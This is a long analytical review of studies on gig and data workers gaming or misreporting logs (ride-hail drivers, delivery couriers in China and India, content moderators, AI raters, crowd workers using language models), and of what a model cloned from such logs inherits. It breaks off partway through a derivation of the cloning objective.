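All of this assumes that drivers earn more when fares surge. In the UK, Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20 percent and later 25 percent, and pay the driver the rest. In February 2023 it began setting the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, starting in London. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, examined the effects using records of 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers obtained these records by using their legal right to request their own data from Uber. Because the audit measures pay and job allocation, it can help show whether the conditions that made the tactics of 2017 profitable still hold, but not whether drivers still use them.

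One of those conditions has weakened. After the change, drivers still got 75 percent of the fare on average, but they often got only 50 to 60 percent, and on some trips Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips. A log-off that pushed up fares might therefore do little to raise drivers' earnings. It might also be harder to arrange, because so many drivers are idle that more of them would have to log off to create a shortage. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

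Log-offs may still work. Uber's pay still depends partly on time and place, so a local shortage of drivers could raise it. The 258 volunteers, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, are also too few to reveal a coordinated log-off at one airport.

The evidence on refusing trips is also mixed. Some drivers suspected that Uber sent them fewer offers after a refusal. One, describing a quiet spell, wondered, "is it because I just rejected two just now?" Binns and colleagues had records for 114 drivers from the year before and the year after the change. Afterward, 93 earned less per hour, and the 21 who did better tended to accept a slightly larger share of requests. Refusing trips may no longer have raised hourly earnings, or these drivers may have accepted more because they got better offers.

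The audit also tested whether drivers' experience of the old pay system would still be useful. The researchers fitted a statistical model to one year's trips, using more than 60 details of each trip, and used it to predict pay in another year. A model fitted to 2021 trips explained about 84 percent of the variation in 2022 pay. A model fitted to 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far less accurately than guessing the average. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' accumulated knowledge may no longer help them.

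Their own results make this less certain. A model fitted to 2017 trips predicted 2023 pay fairly well, and one fitted to 2019 trips predicted 2024 pay nearly as well as one fitted to 2023 trips. If the new rules had wiped out the old patterns, those models should have failed too. The 2022 records may be part of the problem, since Uber changed the meaning of at least one field that February.

### What drivers know and why they refuse

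Drivers in these models have information that real drivers often have to guess. Garg and Nazerzadeh assume that drivers know how often requests arrive and how likely a surge is to end, and Castro and colleagues assume that drivers know the length of the queue and their place in it. Some real drivers do think along these lines. One driver quoted by Garg and Nazerzadeh disliked short trips most "in a waning surge zone". Another driver might refuse the same trip because the pickup was too far away or because it was nearly time to go home, and the log entry would be the same.

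A model can therefore show that drivers would earn more by refusing some trips, but not whether they refuse for that reason or how many do. To find out, a researcher would need logs of both refused requests and completed trips from before and after a change in the pay rule. If drivers turned down short trips under a multiplicative surge and began accepting them once the surge was additive, pay would be the likely explanation.

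## Delivery logs checked against sensors and audits

An economic model can show that a false log entry would benefit a worker, but counting false entries requires a second record of the same events. Delivery companies in China and India have compared delivery logs with Bluetooth signals, phone locations and call histories. These comparisons give error rates, which interviews and forum posts can't, although the second record also contains errors.

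### Early arrivals in Shanghai

Eleme's business managers installed Bluetooth transmitters, which cost $8 each, in restaurants and shops during their regular visits. Ding and colleagues compared one month of couriers' arrival reports with the arrivals detected using the transmitters. They found that 28.6 percent of the reports were within a minute of the detected time, and 19.6 percent were more than ten minutes early.

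*TransLoc* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) gives the same two percentages but describes a different sample. It covers one week, with 14,743 orders, 565 couriers and 128 merchants, only 27 of which had transmitters. Two random samples of that size from the same pool would match to the decimal on both percentages less than one time in fifty. The papers also share several authors, so they most likely describe a single measurement in different ways and should count as one piece of evidence about couriers in Shanghai.

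The restaurants weren't chosen at random either. Ding, Liu and colleagues report in *From Conception to Retirement* that Eleme chose 12,109 of its 57,223 Shanghai merchants after asking its accountants which were profitable. Couriers may report differently at quieter restaurants.

Yang and colleagues also found that couriers reported their arrival more than a minute before it happened on 55.2 percent of orders and more than a minute after on 1.6 percent. These and the accurate reports make up 85.4 percent of orders, leaving about one in seven unaccounted for. Even if all of those were reported late, early reports would still outnumber late ones by more than three to one.

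Yang and colleagues attribute the early reports to Eleme's penalty for late deliveries, which couriers can shift to the restaurant by pressing "arrived" early. Forgetfulness can't explain these reports, because a courier who forgets to press "arrived" on the way in will press it late.

Some early reports may still be innocent. A courier might press the button at the entrance to a mall, while one hand is free, and reach the restaurant a few minutes later. In a mall that Yang and colleagues studied, couriers' walking times from the same entrance to the same restaurant had a standard deviation of nearly four minutes. A slow walk could explain many reports that were three or four minutes early, but it is less likely to explain the fifth of reports that were more than ten minutes early.

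Yang and colleagues also tested whether each courier had a consistent reporting habit. Satellite positions show when a courier arrives at a street-side restaurant, so the researchers could compare a courier's reporting errors there with the same courier's errors indoors. For 75.8 percent of couriers, a statistical test found no significant difference, but the average courier had only 26 orders that week, so the test could easily have missed a real one. As stronger evidence of a consistent habit, the researchers learned how early couriers tended to report outdoors, adapted this to indoor restaurants, and got good estimates of when couriers really arrived.

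### A warning that couriers could dismiss

Eleme began losing working transmitters as soon as it had installed them, as batteries failed and restaurants closed. It replaced them with the system that used restaurants' own phones. That system warned couriers who pressed "arrived" before it had detected them, and they could then choose "Try Later" or submit the report anyway by choosing "Confirm".

Before Eleme added the warning, 36.1 percent of reports nationwide were within 30 seconds of the detected arrival. The share rose to 49.5 percent after three months, but only to 50.3 percent after ten. The warning probably helped, although Ding and colleagues had no control group. These figures can't be compared directly with those from Shanghai, which came from a different detector and used a one-minute limit.

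Ding and colleagues write that 14.2 percent of users improved their behavior. That figure equals the difference between 50.3 and 36.1, so it appears to be the percentage-point rise in accurate reports rather than the share of couriers who improved. A small group of couriers might have stopped making early reports altogether, or many might have made them slightly less often.

The researchers also looked at three months of couriers' responses to the warning in one city. They used transmitters and GPS traces to work out afterward which warnings were correct. In the first month, couriers chose "Try Later" for about half of the correct warnings and "Confirm" for about half of the wrong ones, possibly because they were trying out the buttons. After that, they confirmed more of their reports, whether or not the warning was correct. Eleme didn't penalize couriers for confirming a false report, and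 the warning didn't come back once they had confirmed.

Ding and colleagues conclude that couriers improved the system more than it improved them, because couriers increasingly overruled it when it was wrong. But a courier who pressed "Confirm" every time, without considering whether the warning was right, would also overrule every wrong one. The more couriers did this, the less useful their clicks are for identifying the detector's mistakes. The team planned to use the clicks as labels to train its next detector, so a courier's habit of dismissing warnings could train it to report arrivals that hadn't happened.

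### Fake delivery attempts in India

Eleme's couriers could save money by reporting early, but workers may also enter false records when they have almost no money at stake. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (Arora, Choudhary and Kireyev, 2026) studies a large Indian parcel company using data from June to November 2019. Its main analysis covers 852 delivery agents in nine cities and about 2.9 million parcels.

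On an average day, an agent set out with 63 parcels and delivered 39. For each failed delivery, the agent had to choose a reason in the app, such as "Consignee unavailable". The company returned a parcel to the seller after three failed attempts. Some agents entered a reason without visiting the address, which the company calls a "fake remark".

To detect fake remarks, the company uses an algorithm that checks where the agent was when they entered the remark and whether they had called the customer. The company keeps the exact rules secret so that agents can't work around them. Managers also phone some customers at random to ask what happened. These checks aren't conclusive. Many Indian addresses are vague, and GPS errors are common, so the algorithm could flag an agent who made an honest attempt at the wrong building. It could also miss an agent who stopped near the right building but never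 went in.

The algorithm flagged an average of 2.7 remarks per agent per day. Arora and colleagues also write that 1.77 percent of parcels had fake remarks, but these figures don't agree, since 2.7 out of 63 is about 4.3 percent. Fake remarks were a small share of the log by either figure, though 98.3 percent of agents had at least one flagged during the study.

Bonuses don't explain the fake remarks. Agents earned a fixed salary plus a small payment for each delivery above a target. One agent had earned an extra 184 rupees that month, or about $2.27, and called it insignificant. A fake remark couldn't have increased this bonus, because the parcel remained undelivered.

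The app let agents honestly mark a parcel "not attempted", but they had a reason to avoid doing so. The company expected them to attempt every parcel, however long it took, and each day managers asked them to explain their failed deliveries in front of their co-workers. An agent who left a parcel unattempted was sure to get a reprimand, while the penalty for a fake remark was harsher but applied only if someone noticed. One agent said that they usually worked 10 or 11 hours and got no time to rest.

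This still counts as metric gaming, because the agent avoids a penalty tied to a measure of whether they attempted every parcel. The Indian app had an honest option, like the "report" button in Eleme's app, but agents who used it got into trouble.

### The effect on the next day's deliveries

Arora and colleagues examined whether fake remarks also affected other parcels. They first compared each agent's deliveries with the number of fake remarks the agent had entered the day before, and found no relationship. But agents may postpone parcels that they expect to deliver easily the next day, and those easy deliveries could hide any harm to the rest in a simple comparison.

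To get around this, they used an instrumental variable, which affects how many fake remarks an agent enters but doesn't otherwise affect how many parcels the agent delivers. Their variable was the average number of fake remarks by co-workers at the same delivery center over the previous seven days. Each agent covers a separate area, so a parcel that one agent skips doesn't add to another's work.

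The researchers first used co-workers' fake remarks to predict how many each agent would enter, then tested whether agents delivered fewer parcels on the day after a high prediction. Because the prediction is based on co-workers' remarks, it shouldn't depend on which parcels the agent found easy to postpone.

In the first step, agents entered fewer fake remarks when their co-workers had entered more. Arora and colleagues suggest that agents expected closer scrutiny at such times. In the second step, each additional fake remark reduced the next day's deliveries by 0.625, or 1.60 percent of the average, and successful first attempts by 0.682, or 1.86 percent. The harm lasted into the following days, and an extra fake remark on each of the three previous days would reduce an agent's deliveries by about 4.5 percent.

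The explanation for the first step creates a problem for the second. Suppose a manager notices many fake remarks and starts watching everyone more closely. Agents might then enter fewer fake remarks and also work harder on all their parcels. The method would attribute the whole increase in deliveries to the drop in fake remarks, and so exaggerate the harm fake remarks do. Arora and colleagues adjust for conditions at each center in each week, which would account for a manager who was strict all week but not for one who became stricter midweek.

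Arora and colleagues give a plausible account of how the harm occurs. They conclude that agents postponed easy parcels, then delivered them first the next day to hide what they had done. Parcels with fake remarks took a median of 4.15 minutes to deliver at the next attempt, compared with 6.41 minutes for new parcels. After an increase in fake remarks, agents also delivered more of these postponed parcels and fewer new ones. But managers may also have pushed agents to deliver the parcels that the algorithm had flagged, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

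In either case, a false record on one day changes what the agent does the next. The second day's log is accurate, because the agent did deliver the postponed parcels first. Even if an engineer deleted every fake remark before training a model, the model could still learn to put yesterday's parcels ahead of new ones.

Arora and colleagues consider fake remarks unethical and reject the idea that agents use them to cope with too much work. Their main evidence is that a fake remark did about as much harm on busy days as on other days. But we can't tell from the amount of harm why an agent entered the remark. They also found more fake remarks when routes were complex or workloads varied a lot, which fits the view that some agents were struggling to finish.

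The advice from Arora and colleagues includes discussing misconduct openly at the end-of-day meetings, partly because agents fear a public reprimand. But the same fear discourages agents from choosing "not attempted". The company could instead stop reprimanding agents for choosing it, at least on days with many parcels. Arora and colleagues doubt that a company could trust its agents with this option, and some agents might use it to go home early. A trial at a few delivery centers could show whether the benefit of a more honest log would outweigh the harm from early departures.

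### Late confirmations at JD

Couriers at JD Logistics, the delivery company of the Chinese retailer JD.com, confirm each delivery on a handheld device. They average more than a hundred deliveries and dozens of pickups a day, and customers expect most pickups within an hour, according to *Learning to Estimate Package Delivery Time in Mixed Imbalanced Delivery and Pickup* (2025). A courier could easily hand over several parcels and confirm them all later.

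*Discovering Actual Delivery Locations from Mis-Annotated Couriers' Trajectories* (Ruan, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes how late confirmations affect JD's records. When a courier confirms a delivery late, the device records the courier's location at that moment instead of the customer's address. Confirming late also makes the delivery look slower than it was, which doesn't help the courier's on-time record, so a heavy workload is a more likely explanation than gaming.

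*Doing in One Go* (Ruan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper, also treats manual confirmation as a burden and proposes estimating the delivery time from the courier's GPS track. The method finds the places where the courier stopped, corrects the address's location using past deliveries, and matches each parcel to a stop. Its estimates were off by 401 seconds on average, according to JD Tech Talk's *Delivery Time Inference Based on Couriers' Trajectories*. That may be accurate enough to save couriers some work, but an average error of nearly seven minutes is too large to show whether a courier confirmed a delivery two minutes early.

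Some JD couriers confirm deliveries early on purpose. *CoMiner*, by Hong, Wang and colleagues, gives two main reasons for inaccurate confirmations. Couriers with many parcels forget to confirm at busy times, and couriers with strict deadlines confirm before they have delivered. In one delivery region, only about half of the confirmations were within 300 meters of the correct address.

This figure doesn't show how common each reason is. A courier who confirms a delivery 500 meters from the customer's door might still be on the way or might have left five minutes earlier. To tell which, a researcher would need to know where the address really is and check whether the courier had already stopped there.

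JD often only needs to correct its map, so it can ignore why a courier confirmed a delivery at the wrong time. In *GenHAR* (2026), for example, motion sensors in couriers' devices show whether they are walking, climbing stairs or driving. If a courier was driving continuously around the time of a confirmation, the system can discard the location recorded with it. This works equally well whether the courier forgot to confirm on time or confirmed early to meet a deadline.

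An engineer training a model to confirm deliveries as couriers do would need to know why couriers confirm some deliveries at the wrong time. Data from couriers who forget would make the model's timing less accurate, while data from couriers under pressure could train it to confirm early.

### Telling mistakes from strategy

If couriers gain from early reports and lose from late ones, a large excess of early reports suggests that some misreporting is strategic. The excess was large at Eleme, while the late confirmations at JD went against the courier's interest. These patterns are evidence about the log as a whole and can't show whether any single entry was strategic.

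Another approach is to check whether false entries vary with the chance of getting caught. In the Indian study, agents entered more fake remarks in areas they knew well, where they could more easily think of an excuse, and fewer when their co-workers had entered many. Simple carelessness seems unlikely to produce this pattern.

A good test of whether the penalty leads Eleme couriers to report early would be to compare the same couriers before and after a change in the penalty, as with refused trips. This would be better than checking whether couriers report early more often when an order is close to its deadline, because a courier who reports early as insurance might do so on every order, before knowing which ones will be late. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues describe a before-and-after comparison of this kind, and the data on the phone-based system end in January 2021.

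The standard of proof should also depend on what the company does with the result. JD tested a system in Hefei that flags deliveries confirmed far from the address. To protect couriers' privacy, it reported results by delivery region instead of by courier. The Indian company told agents which of their remarks it had flagged, so an error could lead to an agent being reprimanded for doing nothing wrong.

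### When the detector is wrong

Eleme's transmitters detected about 98 percent of arrivals in an early trial at one shopping mall. Across Shanghai, they detected 86.3 percent, and the phone-based system detected 80.8 percent. Ding and colleagues could count the missed arrivals because a courier who had delivered the food must have picked it up. After the phone-based system expanded nationwide, it detected 84 percent of arrivals at restaurants with Android phones but only 38 percent at those with iPhones, because Apple restricts Bluetooth broadcasts by apps running in the background.

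The phone-based system was more likely to miss a courier who stayed only a minute or two than one who stayed seven minutes. A courier who finds the food ready and leaves at once is therefore more likely to get a wrong warning.

A warning also becomes less reliable as fewer couriers report early, which gives couriers more reason to ignore it. Suppose the system misses 20 percent of arrivals and warns every courier whose arrival it hasn't detected. If 55 of 100 reports are early, it gives 55 correct warnings and 9 wrong ones, so a courier has good reason to believe it. If only 10 reports are early, it gives 10 correct warnings and 18 wrong ones.

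Where Eleme can reliably detect a courier's arrival, it can report the arrival automatically instead of issuing a warning. The courier then doesn't have to press anything, so the log contains no early press for a model to copy. More accurate arrival times may also help the company assign orders. Late deliveries fell by 0.7 percentage points more at participating restaurants than at similar ones nearby.

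GPS tracks are no easier to interpret. One courier told Meng and colleagues that a route around a traffic jam looks like an unnecessary "bent line" on the customer's map. Another admitted that some couriers take winding routes because they have accepted too many orders. Software that flagged every detour would flag both kinds of route.

People can also interfere with the detectors. Someone could copy a restaurant's Bluetooth signal and broadcast it at the mall entrance, so that couriers seemed to arrive before they reached the restaurant. Eleme makes this harder by changing the signals' codes every day. Restaurants can interfere more easily because they can turn off their own signal at any time. A restaurant that is behind with an order could keep its signal off while the courier waits, then turn it back on when the food is ready. The system would record that the courier had just arrived,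 and the courier could be blamed for the delay. Ding and colleagues say few couriers complained of this. Couriers still reported their own arrivals, and some took time-stamped photos at the restaurant as evidence.

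## Moderators and data labelers, whose decisions become training labels

A beacon in a restaurant can show that a courier reported arriving before they did, but no sensor can check a moderator's log entry, such as "remove, hate speech", because it records a judgment. The platform has to ask another person, who may also be wrong.

The log entry can also be used directly to train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. The moderator's decision serves as the label, the category the classifier learns to give the post. If moderators repeatedly click "keep" on a kind of post that breaks the rules, a classifier trained on their log will learn to label such posts "keep" as well.

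Some data labelers work as AI raters. They score a language model's answers or pick the better of two, and developers then train the model to give the kind of answer raters prefer. Raters also evaluate search results. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google results through a contractor, described the job in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Gill sees the results from two versions of the search algorithm side by side and ranks them.

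### What an honest minority judgment costs

Suppose a moderator who speaks a regional dialect comes across an insult in it and is sure the post breaks the hate speech rule. Most auditors don't speak the dialect, and she expects four out of five to leave the post up. She gets a point if the auditor agrees with her and nothing otherwise.

| Her decision | Auditor leaves it up (80%) | Auditor removes it (20%) | Average score |
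|---|---|---|---|
| Remove (her honest judgment) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Leave up (her guess at the auditor's) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The moderator scores four times as much by leaving up a post she believes the rule forbids. The log then contains a wrong label, and the auditor will probably confirm that label. Scoring labelers on agreement with the majority creates the same incentive, except that they try to match the other labelers instead of an auditor.

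When moderators guess the auditor's answer, it often does no harm. A platform wants moderators to apply its policy instead of their own opinions, and a trained auditor may know the policy better than they do. Guessing makes the labels worse when the moderator knows something the auditor doesn't.

Moderators also disagree for reasons unrelated to their scores. Facebook's reviewers often make different calls on hate speech, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator*. It points out that critics blame culture for an Indian moderator's mistakes, but blame complicated guidelines or poor training for the mistakes of moderators in general.

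### Accuracy scores at Facebook's contractors

Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated posts for Facebook in Phoenix, Arizona. Facebook told its contractors to put accuracy, measured by agreement with its own employees, ahead of every other metric. The target was 95 percent, and the Phoenix site was at about 92. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that a Cognizant site in Tampa regularly missed a target of 98 percent.

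One Phoenix moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook selected 50 or 60 at random, a second Cognizant employee reviewed them, and Facebook staff checked some of those reviews. Even a correct decision to remove a post counted as an error if Miguel gave the wrong reason. He could make only two or three errors in the weekly sample and still meet the target. Even a moderator who agreed with the auditors 95 percent of the time in the long run would miss the target by chance in more than a third of weeks.

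Moderators who scored below 95 percent risked losing their jobs, so they had good reason to appeal, which they called "getting the point back". Cognizant prohibited them from lobbying auditors directly, but two former auditors said it happened regularly. One said that five or six times in a year, moderators waited for him in the parking lot and threatened to beat him up over a ruling. A log that stored only the final ruling wouldn't show whether a moderator had gamed the metric by using threats to reverse a correct ruling or had corrected the record by appealing a wrong one.

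Many errors had nothing to do with gaming. During events such as the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers would tell moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up. Six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because Facebook's internal news feed showed them an outdated instruction first. A classifier trained on those decisions would get opposite labels for the same video.

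Fatigue probably caused other errors. Miguel reviewed up to 400 posts a day, spending less than 30 seconds on each. Moderators had nine minutes of "wellness time" a day to recover from disturbing posts. One former moderator said he had used marijuana at work almost daily. A Facebook spokeswoman said these accounts did not reflect the day-to-day experience of most contractors.

Audits may miss a mistake that the auditor shares. Miguel complained that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision would count as correct. Moderators told Newton that conspiracy theories spread among staff who reviewed them all day, and that one auditor promoted the idea that the Earth is flat. A moderator who leaves up a false post because he believes it isn't gaming anything, and an auditor who believes it too will mark the decision as accurate.

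Newton's interviews show that moderators were under strong pressure to agree with auditors. They are weaker evidence that moderators went against their own reading of the policy to do so. Miguel found a post about sterilizing autistic people offensive but left it up because Facebook's policy allowed it, so he was doing the intended task.

### Speed targets in India

Moderators in India gave clearer accounts of changing their decisions to save time. For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 of them and watched some work over a shared screen. The moderators typically had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That is as many as Miguel reviewed in a week, and it leaves about 19 seconds per item without breaks. Platforms also expected at least 95 percent accuracy.

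Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators*, describe a moderator who skipped posts that the system had flagged for de-ranking, which makes a post less visible without removing it. De-ranking took four steps in the software, while removing a post took two. The posts she skipped often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. The university's account adds that moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove posts flagged for de-ranking altogether.

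Both shortcuts are metric gaming, because they help a moderator meet the speed target at the expense of the task, but they affect the training data differently. If she skips a post that calls for de-ranking, the log has no label from her, and a classifier will have fewer examples of such posts to train on. If she removes it, the log has a label that is too harsh. An engineer could reduce the second problem by making removal and de-ranking take the same number of steps, as Chatterjee and colleagues recommend.

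Another moderator's supervisor told her to remove every word that the software highlighted in yellow on a profile, and she did so without considering the context. She wasn't gaming the system, since she was following instructions, but the label she produced contains no information beyond the software's word list. A classifier trained on many such decisions would largely learn that list, although the company would believe it had learned from human judgment.

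Over time, moderators also reduced long guidelines to a short list of dos and don'ts. This might be a sensible way to cope with 19 seconds per item and even make their decisions more consistent, but it would still lead them to miss violations that aren't on the list.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common these habits are, but other research describes the same pressures. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, based on 38 interviews during fieldwork in India, reports that workers had targets for both quality and quantity and made decisions within a few seconds. *Engineered precarities* (2026), published by the German development agency GIZ, describes volume and accuracy requirements and a low tolerance for mistakes among moderators and data workers more generally.

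### Moderators who say they trained their replacements

In July 2025 about 50 people protested near TikTok's Berlin offices with a banner that read "we trained your machines, pay us what we deserve", according to AFP's *TikTok Germany moderators raise alarm over layoff plans* (2025). The company planned to close its German trust and safety department of about 150 employees. Heise's *Berlin* reported that moderators there had trained the AI that was taking their jobs, and that TikTok would give the rest of the work to outside contractors. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported that by November 2026 dismissed moderators were fighting the company's shift to AI.

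More than 200 of Google's AI raters lost their contracts in 2025, and some had a similar fear that they had trained the systems that replaced them (Goreja, 2025). If they and the moderators are right, companies have used their decisions as labels, but we still wouldn't know which decisions, or whether the companies first removed the ones that workers had made to meet a target.

It is less clear what Meta's systems learned from. In June 2026 the company said that AI did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). It aimed for more than 90 percent for some formats by the end of the year and planned to use its own large language models (The News International, 2026, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*). A language model can apply a written policy without training on moderators' past decisions, so Meta's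 models may not be imitating moderators.

Meta says its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations. But some of its employees say the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be true, because an average can hide poor results in less common languages.

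The 13 percent figure also depends on what Meta counts as a mistake. If a mistake means a disagreement with an auditor, a model trained on audited decisions could score better than human moderators by predicting auditors' decisions more accurately, including the wrong ones.

### Time limits and paid spam

Many AI raters also work under time limits. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Some had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those workers said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The organizers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted those with complaints. Ed Stackhouse, a former rater who assessed answers from Google's Bard chatbot, said raters could get two minutes for work that needed 15, according to Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back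 to bite it* (2023).

A rater who hurries may be following the company's instructions rather than gaming its metrics. Google's guidelines told raters to judge some answers from what they already knew or a quick web search, without a "rigorous fact check", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. One training example concerned the dosage of a blood pressure drug.

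According to Android Authority, Google also told people rating Gemini, Bard's successor, that when a question was outside their expertise, they should rate the parts they understood and add a note saying they lacked the expertise. A rater who does this is honest about the rating's limits, but if an engineer trains a model on the scores without the notes, a layperson's guess about cardiology will count as much as a cardiologist's opinion.

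The evidence of deliberate gaming is stronger at Scale AI, which hires freelancers to produce training data. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an investigation by the magazine *Inc.*, based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, a program meant to supply Google with expert work received large amounts of "spam" (the documents' term), including gibberish, incorrect information and explanations written by GPT models. Many of the spammers got paid, and some whom the company caught came back by using a VPN to hide their location.

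Scale also tried excluding contributors from certain countries, including Kenya and Venezuela. This would have removed honest workers along with spammers, and contributors could get around it with a VPN.

Submitting gibberish for pay is gaming under almost any description of the task. It is less certain that the spam ended up in a model. Scale disputes the story and says it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers, but a former manager who reviewed the work said there weren't enough people to track down the spammers.

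### Crowd workers who used language models

A worker who gets a fixed fee for each piece of writing can earn more per hour by having a language model write it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated how many workers did this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Around June 1, 2023, they offered a dollar for a summary of about 100 words of a medical research abstract. They received 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers.

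Existing detectors weren't good enough. GPTZero, for example, identified only six of ten summaries the researchers generated with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier on 320 ChatGPT summaries and on human summaries from a study that predated ChatGPT. It was 99 percent accurate on summaries left out of its training, and 97 percent accurate when the abstracts were left out too.

The classifier rated 21 of 46 summaries (46 percent) as more likely synthetic than human, and it gave 15 of them (33 percent) a probability above 98 percent of being synthetic. The published range of 33 to 46 percent comes from using these two cutoffs. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, and the confidence intervals for the two estimates together run from 20 to 61 percent.

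The researchers also recorded workers' keystrokes, which they did not give to the classifier. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier correctly labeled all five as human, even at the stricter cutoff. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, it labeled 10 as synthetic. These results support the estimate, although five typed summaries are too few to rule out a substantial false alarm rate.

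*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) was a follow-up with larger samples on another site, Prolific. On July 3, 2023, the researchers gave 168 workers the same kind of task and estimated that about a third used a language model. Later that month they randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. Estimated use was 27.6 percent with no restrictions. It fell to 15.9 percent when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Asking workers to summarize "in your own words" made little difference.

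Asking workers afterward whether they had used a language model was not reliable. Of the 31 who left strong signs of having used one, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in stray text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

Whether this is metric gaming depends on what the customer wanted. The synthetic summaries kept 40 percent of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31 percent for human ones, so a customer who wanted an informative summary may have got a better one. But the synthetic summaries were also much more alike, and a researcher studying how people summarize would have received a false record of human writing. Workers in the first study had not been told to avoid language models, so those in the second who used them despite a direct request not to are a clearer case of gaming.

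In either case, a model trained on the summaries would partly imitate ChatGPT, much as a model trained on automatic bids in Jakarta would imitate an app.

Both estimates date from the summer of 2023, and Veselovsky and colleagues expected them to go out of date quickly. Some tools could already read images or work without copying and pasting, so the obstacles that helped then probably help less now. The method also needs text. When a labeler only clicks "keep" or "remove", the click looks the same whether the labeler or a language model made the decision.

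### Hidden tests, peer prediction and recorded disagreement

A company can hide test items, whose answers it already knows, among the real ones. This works well against careless clicking. Someone who chooses at random between two answers has less than one chance in a thousand of getting all ten of ten tests right. A worker who always clicks "keep" would pass every test where "keep" is correct, so the tests need to include enough violations.

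Hidden tests are less useful against a worker who gives every item to a capable language model, because the model will probably pass. They also depend on a correct answer key. If the person who wrote the key misread a dialect insult, a moderator who understands the insult will fail. Failing a test also won't deter someone who can open a new account the same day.

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for work that has no answer key. One simple version pays two workers for agreeing on the same post, with a deduction based on how often they would agree by chance. The company estimates that rate by comparing their answers on different posts.

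Suppose a fifth of posts break the rules, and honest labelers judge nine in ten posts correctly and make errors independently of one another. Honest labelers then remove 26 percent of posts. The table shows a labeler's average payment per post under simple agreement and under peer prediction.

| What the labeler and their peer do | Agreement only | Agreement minus chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 0.82 | 0.20 |
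| Labeler always clicks "keep", peer is honest | 0.74 | 0 |
| Both always click "keep" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both remove the 26% of posts with a highlighted word | 1.00 | 0.38 |

If the company pays labelers only for agreement, they earn the most when they all give the same answer without reading the posts. Subtracting chance agreement fixes this, because workers who always give the same answer agree just as often on different posts as on the same post. But labelers can still earn more than honest ones by all following the same irrelevant cue, such as the yellow highlighting in India. Labelers who all use the same language model could benefit in the same way, since its answers would tend to match.

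The rule doesn't always protect the honest minority either. Suppose the moderator who understands the dialect thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a peer will remove the post, and peers remove 26 percent of posts overall. Then "remove" loses her 0.06 on average and "keep" earns her 0.06. If peers removed only 10 percent of posts overall, "remove" would earn her 0.10 and "keep" would lose her 0.10. The rule rewards an answer that is more common for this post than for others, even if most people would give a different one. Labelers would also have to understand and trust the rule before it could change what they do.

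The third remedy is to keep a record of how labelers disagree. If seven labelers out of ten would remove a post, an engineer can record 70 percent instead of "remove" and train the classifier to predict that figure. The platform still has to decide whether to remove the post, but it can send close cases to someone who speaks the dialect. Collecting several judgments on each post costs more than collecting one.

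The three dissenters might understand the post better than the others, or they might be tired or clicking at random. Their other answers can help tell these apart. A dialect speaker's dissent should cluster in posts in that dialect, a tired labeler's should increase late in the shift, and a random clicker's should be spread across all posts. An engineer can only check this if the log keeps each labeler's answers.

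Recording disagreement also won't help much if the company still pays labelers for agreeing. The moderator in the first example would click "leave up" to protect her score, so her real opinion would never reach the log.

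## What a cloned policy inherits from its demonstrators

What a model learns from a log that contains gaming depends on how cloning works, and much of that is arithmetic.

### The cloning objective

Suppose couriers face a similar situation 100 times, such as a mall restaurant at lunchtime with 20 minutes left on the order. They press "arrived" early 55 times and on arrival 45 times, which is about the share of early reports that Yang and colleagues measured in Shanghai. An engineer fits a model that assigns probability q to pressing early.

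The usual training loss for each log entry is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the courier's action. The loss is near zero if that probability was high and very large if it was close to zero. For these 100 entries the total is

−55 log q − 45 log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 55/q = 45/(1 − q), so the loss is smallest when q is 0.55. A model that minimizes this loss therefore presses early exactly as often as the couriers did.

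The same holds for any number of situations and actions. Write π_W(a|s) for the probability that workers take action a in situation s, and π(a|s) for the model's probability. As the log grows, the average loss in situation s approaches

−Σ π_W(a|s) log π(a|s)

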